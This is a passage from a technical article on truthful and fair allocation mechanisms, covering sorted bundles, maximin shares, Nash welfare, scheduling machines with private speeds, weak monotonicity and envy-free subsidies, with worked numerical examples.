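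The truthful payments of 13, 1 and 0 are also those of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss her presence causes the others. Without the person with value 4, the other two would move up to bundles of weight 13 and 9 and get 39 + 9 = 48. With her, they get 27 + 8 = 35, so she pays the difference, 13. Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2010), in *Truth and Envy with Capacitated Valuations*, credit the economist Leonard with proving in 1983 that VCG payments leave no envy when each person receives at most one item. Here, each ready-made bundle counts as one item. When people can use different numbers of items, the result fails. In a two-good example by Cohen and colleagues, one person can use only one good and pays 1 for it, while the other gets the second good for free, so the first would like to swap.

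### Half a maximin share and more welfare

The maximin share is harder to work with, because finding a partition that guarantees it is NP-hard. For two people, it means splitting the goods as evenly as possible. Let μ be the weight of the maximin share. The algorithm of Barman and colleagues starts from an estimate of μ that is never too high and falls short by at most a small fraction ε. The organiser can compute such an estimate in polynomial time with a method that Gerhard Woeginger devised for scheduling jobs on machines. She then calls a good large if it weighs at least the estimate, tiny if it weighs less than half of it, and medium otherwise, and proceeds in four phases:

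1. She makes each medium good a bundle of its own.
2. She fills further bundles with tiny goods and starts a new one whenever the current bundle reaches half the estimate. If the last bundle never gets that far, she sets its goods aside.
3. She makes single-good bundles from the large goods, starting with the lightest, until there are n − 1 bundles in all.
4. She puts everything that is left into the last bundle.

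If the first or second phase produces n or more bundles, she keeps n − 1 of them and puts all the other goods into the nth. She always finishes by sorting.

A small example shows every phase except the first. Three people share goods of weight 12, 10, 3, 3 and 2. The partition {12}, {10} and {3, 3, 2} gives the best guarantee, so μ is 8, and the organiser looks for bundles of weight at least 4. There are no medium goods. The two goods of weight 3 form a bundle, and the good of weight 2 is left over for now. The good of weight 10 forms the second bundle, and the goods of weight 12 and 2 form the last. The bundles weigh 14, 10 and 6, whereas those in the partition that meets the full maximin share weigh 12, 10 and 8.

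The general proof compares the algorithm's bundles with those of the best allocation that gives everyone the full maximin share. Suppose for simplicity that the estimate is exact. Every bundle the algorithm makes from medium and tiny goods weighs less than μ, and the goods set aside weigh less than μ/2. In the fair allocation, each bundle without a large good weighs at least μ, so it cannot have more bundles made from medium and tiny goods alone than the algorithm does. Its other bundles each contain at least one large good, so there are enough large goods for the algorithm to complete its n bundles, each weighing at least μ/2. If the estimate may be slightly low, the guarantee becomes (1/2 − ε) of the maximin share.

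Each of the algorithm's bundles except the heaviest either weighs at most μ, the least that any bundle weighs in the fair allocation, or consists of one of the lightest large goods. When the bundles in each allocation are sorted by weight, these bundles are no heavier than their counterparts in the fair allocation. The total weight is the same, so the algorithm's heaviest bundle, which goes to the highest bidder, must be at least as heavy as the fair allocation's. The algorithm's weights therefore majorize those of the fair allocation with β = 1, and social welfare is at least as high.

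In the running example μ is 9. If the organiser knows this exactly, the goods of weight 6 and 5 are medium, and those of weight 4, 3 and 3 are tiny. The first phase makes the bundles {6} and {5}. The second completes a third bundle out of tiny goods, so the organiser stops, keeps {6} and {5}, and puts everything else into the last bundle, which weighs 19. Social welfare is 76 + 18 + 5 = 99. The best allocation that gives everyone the full maximin share has bundles of weight 12, 9 and 9, and its social welfare is 84.

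The algorithm can beat this benchmark because it has to meet a weaker constraint. Starting from 12, 9 and 9, it moves 3 units from the person with value 3 and 4 units from the person with value 1 to the person with value 4. Welfare rises by 28 − 9 − 4 = 15. The person with the lowest value is left with 5 units, a little over half of her maximin share. The allocation isn't EF1 either, because the heaviest bundle still weighs 10 without its heaviest good. Its welfare can therefore also exceed 93, the most possible under EF1.

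Half a maximin share may not be a fair share, and the theorem compares an allocation that meets this relaxed requirement with one that meets the full requirement. But a fast algorithm has to relax the requirement, because it could not even find a partition that meets it in full. Barman and colleagues prove that finding the exact maximum social welfare remains NP-hard even when each person need only receive a quarter of her maximin share.

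### Nash welfare with common weights

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the values v_i × w(A_i), which equals the geometric mean of the v_i multiplied by the geometric mean of the weights w(A_i). Only the second factor depends on the allocation, so the same partition maximizes Nash welfare for all possible bids, and who gets which bundle does not affect it.

Finding that partition is NP-hard even for two people, as *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization* (2022) notes. Barman and colleagues use an approximation scheme by Nguyen and Rothe that, for any fixed ε > 0, runs in polynomial time and gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the best Nash welfare. They run it on the public weights and sort the resulting bundles, which gives a truthful auction with the same guarantee.

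The scheme relies on cumbersome integer programming, so they also suggest a simpler algorithm from *Greedy Algorithms for Maximizing Nash Social Welfare* (2018). It goes through the goods from heaviest to lightest and adds each one to the currently lightest bundle. The resulting allocation is EFX, and the maximum Nash welfare is at most 1.061 times the welfare it achieves. In the running example, the algorithm produces bundles of 12, 9 and 9, with a geometric mean of 9.91. The best partition, with bundles of 11, 10 and 9, reaches 9.97.

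The simple greedy method is hard to improve on in practice. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations*, trained a neural network to divide goods that everyone values identically, and tested it on 3,000 instances with up to 20 people and 100 goods. When all the goods were known in advance, the network's average Nash welfare matched the greedy method's to four decimal places.

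An organiser who cares mainly about EF1 gives up little Nash welfare. With common weights, every EF1 partition achieves at least e^(−1/e), or about 69%, of the best Nash welfare. Yang and colleagues sharpen this known result for small goods, showing that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε² if each good weighs at most a fraction ε of the average bundle. The round-robin bundles in the example have a geometric mean of 9.78, about 98% of the best.

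### Who receives the extra welfare

Social welfare includes the money that ends up with the organiser. The next table shows the results of sorting each partition from the running example and applying Myerson's payments, assuming the partition is fixed before the bidding.

| Weights | How the partition arises | Social welfare | Total payments | Left to the three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 10, 9 | Highest Nash welfare | 83 | 5 | 78 |
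| 12, 9, 9 | Greedy method | 84 | 9 | 75 |
| 13, 9, 8 | Round-robin | 87 | 14 | 73 |
| 15, 9, 6 | Best EF1 allocation | 93 | 24 | 69 |
| 19, 6, 5 | Maximin-share algorithm | 99 | 41 | 58 |
| 30, 0, 0 | All goods in one bundle | 120 | 90 | 30 |

As social welfare rises, the three people keep less after payments. The winner of the heaviest bundle values an extra unit in it at 4 but pays 3, the amount the next bidder would have given, so she gains 1. Whoever gives up that unit loses its whole value and saves little in payments. Compared with round-robin, the maximin-share algorithm adds 12 to social welfare but leaves each of the three people worse off, with 36, 17 and 5 instead of 39, 26 and 8.

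A random assignment without payments would leave them with 80 on average, more than any row of the table. This depends on the highest values being fairly close together. If the values were 4, 0 and 0, the sorted round-robin bundles would give the first person 52 without charging her, while a random assignment would give her 40 on average. Sorting therefore suits an advertising platform, which is partly meant to raise revenue, better than it suits three siblings, unless they can refund the money without rewarding lies.

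### A remark about personal weights

Barman and colleagues briefly consider a wider setting, in which person i values a bundle S at v_i × w_i(S). The weights w_i are public and can differ between people, and only v_i is private. They prove that even roughly approximating the best social welfare under EF1 is NP-hard in this setting. For Nash welfare, an existing algorithm gets within a factor of e^(1/e), about 1.45, of the optimum when people's additive valuations differ, and they state that a sorted allocation of its output keeps this guarantee.

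A case with two goods contradicts this. Suppose Ann's public weights are 1 for a and 0.01 for b, and Ben's are 0.01 for a and 1 for b. Nash welfare is highest when Ann gets a and Ben gets b. To sort, the organiser must decide which bundle goes to the higher bidder. If she chooses a and Ben bids more than Ann, each receives the good they weight at 0.01, and Nash welfare falls to a hundredth of its best value. If she chooses b, the same happens when Ann bids more.

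Sorting also prevents truthfulness here. Suppose the higher bidder gets a, and Ann bids 2. By his own measure, Ben receives a weight of 1 if he bids 1 and 0.01 if he bids 3. His weight falls as his bid rises, so no payments can make the rule truthful.

Leaving out the sorting fixes the problem. The algorithm chooses each bundle for a particular person using only public weights. If everyone keeps the bundle meant for her, no bid affects the outcome, so the rule is truthful with zero payments and the guarantee still holds. The same applies to any better algorithm, such as the one in Viswanathan's *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm* (2026), which lowers the factor by a small constant.

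With common weights, too, Barman and colleagues describe sorting as a way to make the Nash auction monotone. A fixed assignment is already monotone, so an organiser who cares only about Nash welfare needs neither bids nor payments. With personal weights, she needs to know how much each person values each good relative to the others. If people have to report these relative values as well, ignoring their bids no longer protects her from lies.

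## Which fairness aims are monotone and which are not?

Sorting reliably gives a monotone rule, but an organiser may prefer to start from an aim, such as the highest possible welfare or the best outcome for the worst-off person. By Myerson's lemma, a truthful auction can achieve such an aim in the single-parameter setting if and only if a monotone rule achieves it.

### Choosing the best allocation from a fixed list

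Suppose the organiser lists the permitted allocations before seeing any bids, and then picks the one with the highest social welfare. Ann raises her bid from y to z, and the organiser's choice changes from allocation S to allocation T. Let s and t be the weights that Ann receives in them, and let R(S) and R(T) be the total values that the others report for their own bundles. The organiser preferred S at the lower bid and T at the higher one, although she could have exchanged either for the other:

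y·s + R(S) ≥ y·t + R(T)

z·t + R(T) ≥ z·s + R(S)

Adding the two lines cancels the others' values and leaves (z − y)·(t − s) ≥ 0. Since z is larger than y, t must be at least s, so the rule is monotone. The argument works for any list and any way of breaking ties. Archer and Tardos prove a version for costs in which the organiser may also add a publicly known bonus or penalty to particular allocations.

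The list may consist of all EF1 allocations, which confirms that computation is the only obstacle to a truthful auction that maximizes welfare among them. It may also consist of the allocations that give everyone their maximin share, or of those with the highest Nash welfare. Bids can't change which allocations meet these criteria, because none of the criteria depends on how one person's scale compares with another's.

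A guaranteed minimum value in money doesn't have this property. Suppose two goods have weights 6 and 3, Ben bids 4, and the organiser maximises welfare among the allocations that give both people a value of at least 6. If Ann bids 1, only the heavier good meets her minimum, so she gets it. If she bids 3, either good does. Welfare is then 18 + 12 = 30 if she gets the heavier good and 9 + 24 = 33 if Ben does, so she gets the lighter one. She receives less because her higher bid made this second allocation permissible.

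### Raising the worst-off person's value

An egalitarian organiser maximises the smallest value that anyone receives. Mu'alem and Schapira (2015) trace this aim to the philosopher John Rawls in *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness*. The two goods are the same as before, but Ben now bids 2. Each person must get one good, since otherwise somebody has nothing. The table gives Ann's value followed by Ben's.

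| Ann's bid | Ann gets weight 6, Ben gets 3 | Ann gets weight 3, Ben gets 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 12 |
| 3 | 18 and 6 | 9 and 12 |

If Ann bids 1, the smaller value is 6 in the first allocation and 3 in the second, so she gets the heavier good. If she bids 3, the smaller value is 6 in the first and 9 in the second, so she gets the lighter one. The rule compensates people who value each unit less by giving them more units, so it rewards Ann for understating her value.

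Payments can't remove this temptation. Let p(1) and p(3) be what she pays after each bid. If her true value is 3, she must not gain by bidding 1:

3·3 − p(3) ≥ 3·6 − p(1), so p(1) − p(3) ≥ 9.

If her true value is 1, she must not gain by bidding 3:

1·6 − p(1) ≥ 1·3 − p(3), so p(1) − p(3) ≤ 3.

The heavier good would have to cost at least 9 more than the lighter one and at most 3 more.

Mu'alem and Schapira prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible minimum, even with two people and two goods. Their proof lets people value the goods in different proportions, but the result also holds in the single-parameter setting. Suppose the goods weigh 100 and 1, and Ben bids 1. If Ann bids 1/100, giving her the heavier good leaves both people with a value of 1, while any other allocation leaves somebody with at most 1/100. If she bids 100, giving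 her the lighter good leaves both with a value of 100, while any other allocation leaves somebody with at most 1. A monotone rule can't give her the heavier good at the low bid and only the lighter one at the high bid, so in one of the two cases it achieves at most 1% of the best minimum. More unequal weights can bring this percentage arbitrarily close to zero.

The organiser can avoid the problem by measuring each person's value as a share of her value for all the goods. Ann's private value then cancels. Maximising the smallest share now means making the lightest bundle as heavy as possible, which is how the maximin share is defined. But this changes the aim. The organiser no longer compensates someone who gets little from each unit, and an egalitarian may have wanted that compensation.

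An aim that compares people's scales can still be monotone. One example, which Mu'alem and Schapira also discuss, is minimising the largest envy anyone feels. If two people get one good each, and the goods have weights 6 and 3, the person with the lighter good envies the other by three times her own value per unit. The organiser therefore gives the heavier good to the higher bidder, as a sorted allocation would. Ann gets it if she bids more than 2.

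### Why the same idea works for chores

Now suppose the two items are chores that take 6 and 3 units of work, and each person has a private cost per unit. The organiser wants to minimise the largest cost that anyone bears, and she pays people for their work. The table above still applies if its entries are costs. If Ann reports a cost of 1 per unit, the larger cost is 6 in the first allocation and 12 in the second, so she gets the bigger chore. If she reports 3, the larger costs are 18 and 12, so she gets the smaller one. (Giving both chores to one person would be worse in either case.)

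The egalitarian rule chose these same allocations for goods, but with chores, truthfulness requires that a person who reports a higher cost get less work, and here Ann does. For the two reports in the table, the bigger chore must pay at least 3 more than the smaller one, or Ann would overstate her cost when it is 1. It must pay at most 9 more, or she would understate her cost when it is 3.

Ann does both chores if she reports a cost below 2/3 per unit, and neither if she reports one above 6. If people who do no chores are paid nothing, she must receive 18 for the smaller chore, 24 for the bigger one and 26 for both. With a true cost of 1, she gains 24 − 6 = 18 by being honest and 18 − 3 = 15 by reporting 3. With a true cost of 3, she gains 9 by being honest and 6 by reporting 1. The organiser needs a budget for these payments. If Ann's cost is 1 and Ben's is 2, the organiser pays them 33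 in total for work that costs them 12.

Archer and Tardos show that the rule is monotone for any number of people and chores, provided that the organiser breaks ties consistently. Let T be the largest total cost for any one person under the current allocation, and suppose Ann raises her reported cost. If her reported total stays at or below T, the allocation is as good as before and no alternative has improved, so the organiser keeps it. If her total now exceeds T, it is the largest, and any allocation that gave her more work would have an even larger maximum. The organiser therefore leaves her work unchanged or reduces it.

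For chores, a much simpler rule also gives a guarantee. Mu'alem and Schapira point out that minimising the total cost, which VCG payments make truthful, always keeps the largest cost any one person bears within a factor of n of the lowest possible. In the single-parameter setting, this rule gives every chore to the person with the lowest cost per unit, which few people would call fair.

### Machines with private speeds

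Computer scientists have studied this problem mainly as a problem of scheduling. Jobs have known sizes, each machine has a private speed, and a job of size 6 takes a machine of speed 2 three units of time. A machine's cost per unit of work is one divided by its speed, and the largest cost is the time at which the last machine finishes, called the makespan. (If every machine has its own time for each job, as in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023), its private information is no longer a single number.)

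Finding the smallest makespan is NP-hard, so schedulers use heuristics. A common one, Largest Processing Time (LPT), assigns jobs from largest to smallest, giving each to the machine that would finish it soonest. Archer and Tardos found a small case in which LPT isn't monotone. There are three jobs, of sizes 2, 1.1 and 1.1, and two machines, one of which has speed 1. If the other machine reports a speed of 0.99, it gets the two smaller jobs, for a total of 2.2. If it reports 1.01, it gets only the largest job, for a total of 2. Because reporting a higher speed can reduce a machine's work, no payments can make LPT truthful.

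If a rule violates monotonicity even slightly, no payments can make it truthful for all possible speeds. Ambrosio and Auletta (2008), in *Deterministic monotone algorithms for scheduling on related machines*, give an example with four jobs of sizes 113.5, 68, 34.01 and 33.995. Against a machine of speed 1, a machine of speed 1.78 receives 181.505 units of work. If the faster machine speeds up by another 78%, it receives 181.5 units, a drop of 0.005.

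Some sensible scheduling aims are not monotone even when the items are chores. Archer and Tardos consider jobs of different importance and minimise the sum of their finishing times, each multiplied by the job's importance. Suppose one job has size 1 and importance 1, another has size 1.1 and importance 0.4, and one of two machines has speed 1. If the other machine has speed 0.95, the best schedule gives it the larger, less important job. If its speed is 1.05, it gets the smaller, more important job. Speeding up therefore reduces the machine's work from 1.1 to 1. Archer and Tardos prove that no truthful mechanism can always come within a factor of 2/√3, about 1.15, of the best schedule, even with unlimited computing time.

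### Repairing the heuristics

One way to make LPT monotone is to restrict the speeds that machines can report. Ambrosio and Auletta prove that this works for two machines if every speed must be a power of some constant c of at least 2, but not if c is 1.78 or less. An organiser can therefore round reported speeds down to powers of 2 and then run LPT. This guarantees a makespan of at most about 3.24 times the optimum, but Ambrosio and Auletta acknowledge that putting every job on the faster machine gives a better guarantee.

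Their method for more machines treats a machine of speed 4 as four identical machines, spreads the jobs over these with LPT, and assigns the resulting loads to the real machines in turn. The method is monotone when speeds are powers of a fixed whole number. In their simulations, the version with speeds rounded to powers of 2 had an average approximation factor of 1.99, compared with 1.38 for ordinary LPT.

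Archer and Tardos's randomized method computes a lower bound on the makespan and gives each machine as much capacity as it could process in that time. It then fills the machines with jobs, starting with the fastest machine and the largest job, and cuts a job in two whenever a machine is full. Each cut job goes at random to one of its two machines, with probabilities equal to the fractions of the job on each. Always choosing the faster machine would keep the makespan within twice the optimum, but that rule isn't monotone. With the random choice, a machine's expected work equals the capacity it had filled, which never grows when its reported speed falls. The makespan is at most three times the optimum for every outcome of the draw, but truth-telling is best only on average over the draw.

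Randomness makes this method truthful but does not shorten its schedules. Archer later lowered the factor to 2. For deterministic methods that handle any number of machines, Andelman, Azar and Sorani reached a factor of 5, and Kovács improved it to 3 and then to 2.8. Algorithms that ignored incentives could already get arbitrarily close to the optimum, so researchers asked whether truthfulness made the problem inherently harder for fast algorithms.

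Dhangwatnotai, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011), in *Truthful Approximation Schemes for Single-Parameter Agents*, identified two reasons why those algorithms weren't monotone. The algorithms considered different sets of schedules depending on the reported speeds, and they compared schedules using rounded job sizes. A small change in one speed could therefore tip the choice in any direction. Their remedy resembles both sorting and the fixed list:

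1. Fix a set of ways to split the jobs into bundles, without looking at the speeds.
2. Turn each split into a schedule by giving heavier bundles to faster machines.
3. Pick the schedule with the smallest makespan exactly, and break ties in a fixed order.

This procedure is monotone for any set of splits. Number the machines from slowest to fastest, and suppose the machine in position k slows down and drops to position j. If the old split still has the same makespan, the procedure keeps it, and the machine gets a bundle no heavier than before. Otherwise the old split now has a bottleneck at some position l between j and k, because only those positions have become slower. The new split must then have a bundle at position l no heavier than the old one. The slowed machine's new bundle is no heavier than the new bundle at l, which is no heavier than the old bundle at l, which is no heavier than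 the machine's old bundle.

The harder task is to find a set of splits that always contains a nearly optimal one and that a computer can search quickly. Dhangwatnotai and colleagues did this by replacing jobs of similar size with jobs of their average size and allowing a few small jobs to be cut. They then undid both changes at random. The resulting makespan is within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum for any fixed ε > 0, but the mechanism is again truthful only in expectation.

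Christodoulou and Kovács (2009), in *A deterministic truthful PTAS for scheduling related machines*, achieved the same guarantee without randomness. Their mechanism keeps the exact job sizes, assigns similar jobs in a fixed order, and uses the smallest jobs to fill the fastest machines. They describe the result as purely theoretical, so the simulations by Ambrosio and Auletta are probably a better guide to what an organiser could run.

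### Maximising the minimum load

Some schedulers try to maximise the smallest processing time of any machine, just as the egalitarian rule maximises the smallest value. A slower machine needs less work to reach a given time, so it gets less. This is monotone because machines bear a cost for each unit of work, whereas with goods it is not monotone to give less to an agent who values each unit more.

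The approach of Christodoulou and Kovács doesn't carry over directly to this aim, and for a time the best deterministic guarantee was a factor of 2 + ε. Epstein, Levin and van Stee (2012), in *A unified approach to truthful scheduling on related machines*, lowered it to 1 + ε. They avoid rounding and search exactly through a collection of schedules that doesn't depend on the speeds. The same method gets within a factor of 1 + ε for the makespan and for compromises between average and worst-case load, such as the square root of the sum of squared loads. These problems are strongly NP-hard, so unless P = NP no algorithm can achieve this for every ε in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. When the number of machines is fixed, monotone algorithms that do so exist for both the makespan and the minimum load.

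The minimum-load problem is also called the Santa Claus problem, after the task of making the least happy child as happy as possible. Its truthful version does not cover the case where children can lie about how much they like presents, because that case is the egalitarian problem with goods.

Even for machines, maximising the minimum load rules out truthful payments that ensure every honest machine at least covers its costs, as Dhangwatnotai and colleagues note. Minimising the makespan doesn't have this drawback. A rule with any guarantee on the minimum load must give each machine some work, however slow it claims to be. The machine's payment would have to cover the cost of that work at every speed it might have reported, and this cost has no upper limit. The organiser must therefore be able to compel machines to take part, or know in advance how slow they can be.

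## What replaces monotonicity when people value the goods differently?

Heirs and flatmates usually disagree about which goods are worth more. Suppose people can still make payments, but each has her own private value for every good. A person's valuation is then no longer a single number that can be raised or lowered, so any test for truthful rules has to be based on how she compares bundles.

### Comparing two reports

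Fix the others' reports, and suppose Ann gets bundle S if she reports the valuation v and bundle T if she reports v′. Her report affects her payment only through the bundle she gets, so the payments are p(S) and p(T). As in the proof of Myerson's lemma, she must not gain by lying in either direction:

v(S) − p(S) ≥ v(T) − p(T)

v′(T) − p(T) ≥ v′(S) − p(S)

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves

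v′(T) − v′(S) ≥ v(T) − v(S).

If a change in Ann's report moves her from S to T, her reported value for T relative to S must not have fallen. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006) call this condition weak monotonicity in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*. With common weights, it becomes (v′ − v)(w(T) − w(S)) ≥ 0, which is ordinary monotonicity.

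Round-robin fails the test. Suppose Ann picks first and Ben reports 1, 10, 9 and 4 for the goods a, b, c and d, as before. If Ann reports 9, 10, 4 and 1, she gets b and then a. If she reports 20, 19, 4 and 1, she gets a, Ben takes b, and she then gets c. In the second case she gets c instead of b, even though she reports valuing b at 15 more than c, up from 6 in the first. For truthful reporting to be optimal for her in both cases, {a, b} would have to cost at least 15 more than {a, c} and at most 6 more, so no payments can make round-robin truthful.

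### Three reports can conflict when no two do

Weak monotonicity compares reports in pairs, which isn't always enough to ensure strategy-proofness. In an example by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person has one of three possible valuations, U, V or W, for the outcomes x, y and z.

| Valuation | x | y | z | The rule's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 55 | 70 | x |
| V | 0 | 60 | 85 | y |
| W | 0 | 40 | 75 | z |

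Every pair of valuations passes. For instance, the rule picks y for V and x for U, and y is worth 60 more than x under V but only 55 more under U. But no prices make everyone report truthfully. If x is free, y must cost at least 55, or a person with valuation U would report V. Outcome z must cost at least 25 more than y, or a person with valuation V would report W. So z costs at least 80, and a person with valuation W, who values z at 75, would rather report U and get x for free.

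A stronger condition, cyclic monotonicity, rules this out. It requires that, for any finite list of valuations, the total value does not rise when each valuation is given the outcome chosen for the next one and the last is given the outcome chosen for the first. Here the total rises from 0 + 60 + 75 = 135 to 55 + 85 + 0 = 140, so the rule violates the condition. *Monotonicity and Implementability*, by Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, attributes to Rochet the theorem that suitable payments exist if and only if a rule is cyclically monotone. The condition is harder to check than weak monotonicity because it covers lists of every length.

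Fortunately, weak monotonicity is sufficient when the possible valuations leave no gaps. Suppose the person could also have any mixture of U, V and W. Mixing them in the proportions 40%, 30% and 30% gives the values 0, 52 and 76. The rule must choose something for this valuation too, and each choice fails a pairwise test:

- If it chooses x, there is a conflict with W, which gets z although z is worth only 75 more than x under W, against 76 here.
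- If it chooses y, there is a conflict with U, which gets x although y is worth 55 more than x under U, against 52 here.
- If it chooses z, there is a conflict with V, which gets y although z is worth 25 more than y under V, against 24 here.

A domain, or set of valuations, is convex if it contains all mixtures of its members. Saks and Yu proved in 2005 that weak monotonicity is sufficient on any convex domain for a deterministic rule with finitely many outcomes. Additive valuations with any non-negative values form a convex domain, so weak monotonicity is the exact test for Ann and Ben. *Convex Choice* (2024) generalises the result to domains where, along any straight line between two types of person, the difference in value between two outcomes either never falls or never rises.

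Ashlagi and colleagues prove a near-converse. If a domain has at least two dimensions and remains non-convex even after its boundary points are added, then no payments can make some weakly monotone rule on it truthful. That rule may use lotteries and may sometimes choose no outcome. Other rules on such a domain may still be truthful.

### One auction for each good

With additive valuations, the organiser can run a separate second-price auction for each good. Ann wins good a and pays Ben's bid of 1. Ben wins goods b, c and d and pays Ann's bids of 9, 4 and 1.

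| | Goods | Value | Payment | Net benefit | Net benefit from the other's goods and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | a | 10 | 1 | 9 | 14 − 14 = 0 |
| Ben | b, c, d | 23 | 14 | 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Honesty is best in each auction, and with additive valuations the result of one doesn't affect what another good is worth, so the whole procedure is truthful. Every good goes to the person who values it most, which maximizes social welfare at 33. No one wants to trade places either, because the price of a good is the highest losing bid, which is at least what the good is worth to anyone who lost it. A person would therefore gain nothing from someone else's purchases at the prices paid, and she never loses on her own.

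Myerson's area formula still gives the payments if Ann shrinks all her reports in the same proportion. Let A(t·v) be her bundle when she multiplies every value by t. If a report of zero leaves her with nothing and costs nothing, her net benefit from honesty is

∫₀¹ v(A(t·v)) dt.

In the example, she wins a once t exceeds 0.1 and never wins anything else, so the integral is 10 × 0.9 = 9. Subtracting this from her value of 10 gives the payment of 1.

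### Fair bundles and fair deals

If Ann's values were ten times as high, at 100, 90, 40 and 10, she would win all four goods, pay 24 and leave Ben with nothing. Ben would not envy her, because she would pay 24 for goods that are worth exactly 24 to him. But if we ignore the payment, her bundle is worth 14 to him even without b, so the allocation is far from EF1.

The appropriate comparison depends on what the payments mean to the people involved. Bidders for advertising slots probably care about the whole deal. A sibling who inherits nothing because another can afford to pay more may take little comfort that the price was too high for him anyway. Unlike the work of Barman and colleagues, most of the earlier auction research they review compares bundles net of payments. In that research, Goldberg and Hartline proved that a truthful auction that leaves no bidder envious once payments are counted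 cannot guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible revenue.

Some allocations leave envy that no payments can remove. Suppose Ben gets the only good, which he values at 6 and Ann values at 10. Ann needs at least 10 in compensation, but then Ben would rather have her money than his good. *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* (Goko, Igarashi and colleagues, 2021) uses a general test by Halpern and Shah. Under this test, payments can remove all envy if and only if no group of people could raise their total value by passing their bundles around a circle. This is the same test as for cyclic monotonicity, but it uses several people's actual valuations instead of one person's possible valuations.

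An allocation with the highest social welfare always passes this test, since otherwise the circle of exchanges would raise welfare further. However, the payments that remove envy may differ from those that make people report truthfully. With additive valuations, the payments in the second-price auctions do both. *Truth, envy, and truthful market clearing bundle pricing* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2011) shows how easily this can fail when people can use only a limited number of goods.

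If everyone has the same capacity, VCG payments still prevent net envy. But even with two people, three goods and capacities of two, no truthful auction that maximises welfare can put a separate price on each good and let everyone choose her favourite bundle. If capacities differ, any envy under VCG is towards someone with a higher capacity. Cohen and colleagues prove that no mechanism can then be truthful, maximise welfare and prevent net envy without paying some participants. For two people with known capacities, a mechanism that makes such payments can meet all three conditions.

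Feldman and Lai, in *Mechanisms and impossibilities for truthful, envy-free allocations*, proved that when a good can be worth less to someone who already has others, no mechanism is always truthful, envy-free and efficient, however much money it pays out.

### When the reports decide what is fair

An organiser who wants fair bundles might choose the EF1 allocation with the highest welfare and charge VCG payments. With common weights this is truthful, because the set of EF1 allocations is fixed before anyone bids. When tastes differ, people's reports affect which allocations count as EF1, so this argument for truthfulness no longer applies.

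Suppose Ben values three goods, a, b and c, at 20, 10 and 6. For both of Ann's reports below, the chosen allocation has higher welfare than any other EF1 allocation.

| Ann's report for a, b and c | Welfare if she gets only b | Welfare if she gets only c | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 26 + 2 = 28 | 30 + 1 = 31, but not EF1 | b |
| 0, 4, 1 | 26 + 4 = 30 | 30 + 1 = 31 | c |

When Ann reports 3, 2 and 1, she cannot be given c alone, because Ben's bundle {a, b} is worth 2 to her even without a. When she reports 0, 4 and 1, c alone is enough, because his bundle is worth nothing to her without b. So she gets b when she values it at 1 more than c, but gets c when she values b at 3 more, which violates weak monotonicity. To make the rule truthful, an organiser would have to charge at least 3 more for b than for c and also at most 1 more, which is impossible even with unlimited computing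 power.

The problem disappears if there are no more goods than people. The organiser can then give each person at most one good, which is EF1 whatever the reports. Among these allocations, the organiser can choose the one with the highest total reported value and charge VCG payments. When there are more goods than people, someone must get at least two, and whether this is fair may depend on the reports.

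The example also leaves open whether another rule could be both EF1 and truthful with payments. The impossibility result cited in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* doesn't settle this, because it applies to rules without money, and payments make more rules truthful.

Computation also becomes a much greater obstacle. With common weights, any sorted EF1 partition reaches half of the best EF1 welfare. With differing tastes, Barman and colleagues prove that for some fixed δ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fraction 1/m^δ of the best EF1 welfare, where m is the number of goods. The proof assumes that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP without error. The limit applies even when everyone is known to report their values honestly.

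The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two joined by a link. Each point becomes a good. One person, Dora, values every good at 1, and for each link another person values only the two goods it joins, both at a tiny amount. If Dora holds both, that person has nothing of value and still envies her after one good is removed. An EF1 allocation therefore can't give Dora any two goods joined by a link. Nearly all the welfare comes from her bundle, so a good approximation of the best welfare would also give a good approximation of the largest unlinked set, which is known to be hard to find.

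### Paying people not to envy

Sometimes the organiser can only pay participants, not charge them, as when an employer compensates staff for unpopular shifts. The organiser then wants to remove envy with the smallest possible subsidy. To fix the scale, we assume that no good is worth more than one dollar to anyone.

Brustle and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the organiser knows the values and they are additive, a subsidy of at most one dollar per person is enough to eliminate envy. *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) proves the same bound when some items may be chores. At least one person needs no subsidy, so the total is at most n − 1 dollars. No smaller total is always enough, because if n people each value a single good at a dollar, the n − 1 people who don't get it must each receive a dollar.

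Valuations don't have to be additive. *Achieving Envy-Freeness with Limited Subsidies under Dichotomous Valuations* (Barman, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) shows that paying each person either zero or one dollar is enough to eliminate envy when an extra good always adds either nothing or one dollar, even if the goods are worth more together than separately. For general valuations in which extra goods never hurt, the best bound on the total subsidy for every number of people n was (n² − n − 1)/2 until *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations* (2026) gave the first bound that grows more slowly than n².

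Truthfulness can require subsidies for people who envy nobody. Goko and colleagues consider two people and one good, which each person values at either one dollar or nothing. If both want the good, one gets it and the other must get a dollar to prevent envy. If the second person doesn't want the good, he envies nobody, but he must still get the dollar. Otherwise, he could get the dollar by claiming to want the good.

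Their mechanism covers valuations for which an extra good adds zero or one dollar and never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. It works in two steps:

1. The organiser hands out useful goods so that welfare is as high as possible and, subject to that, the bundles are as equal as possible. Nobody gets a good that adds nothing for her.
2. She pays a dollar to each person whose bundle is smaller than the largest one and is also as small as it could be in any equally good allocation.

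For example, if two people each want all three goods, one gets two goods and the other gets one good and a dollar. The mechanism is truthful and envy-free, maximises welfare, runs in polynomial time and costs at most n − 1 dollars.

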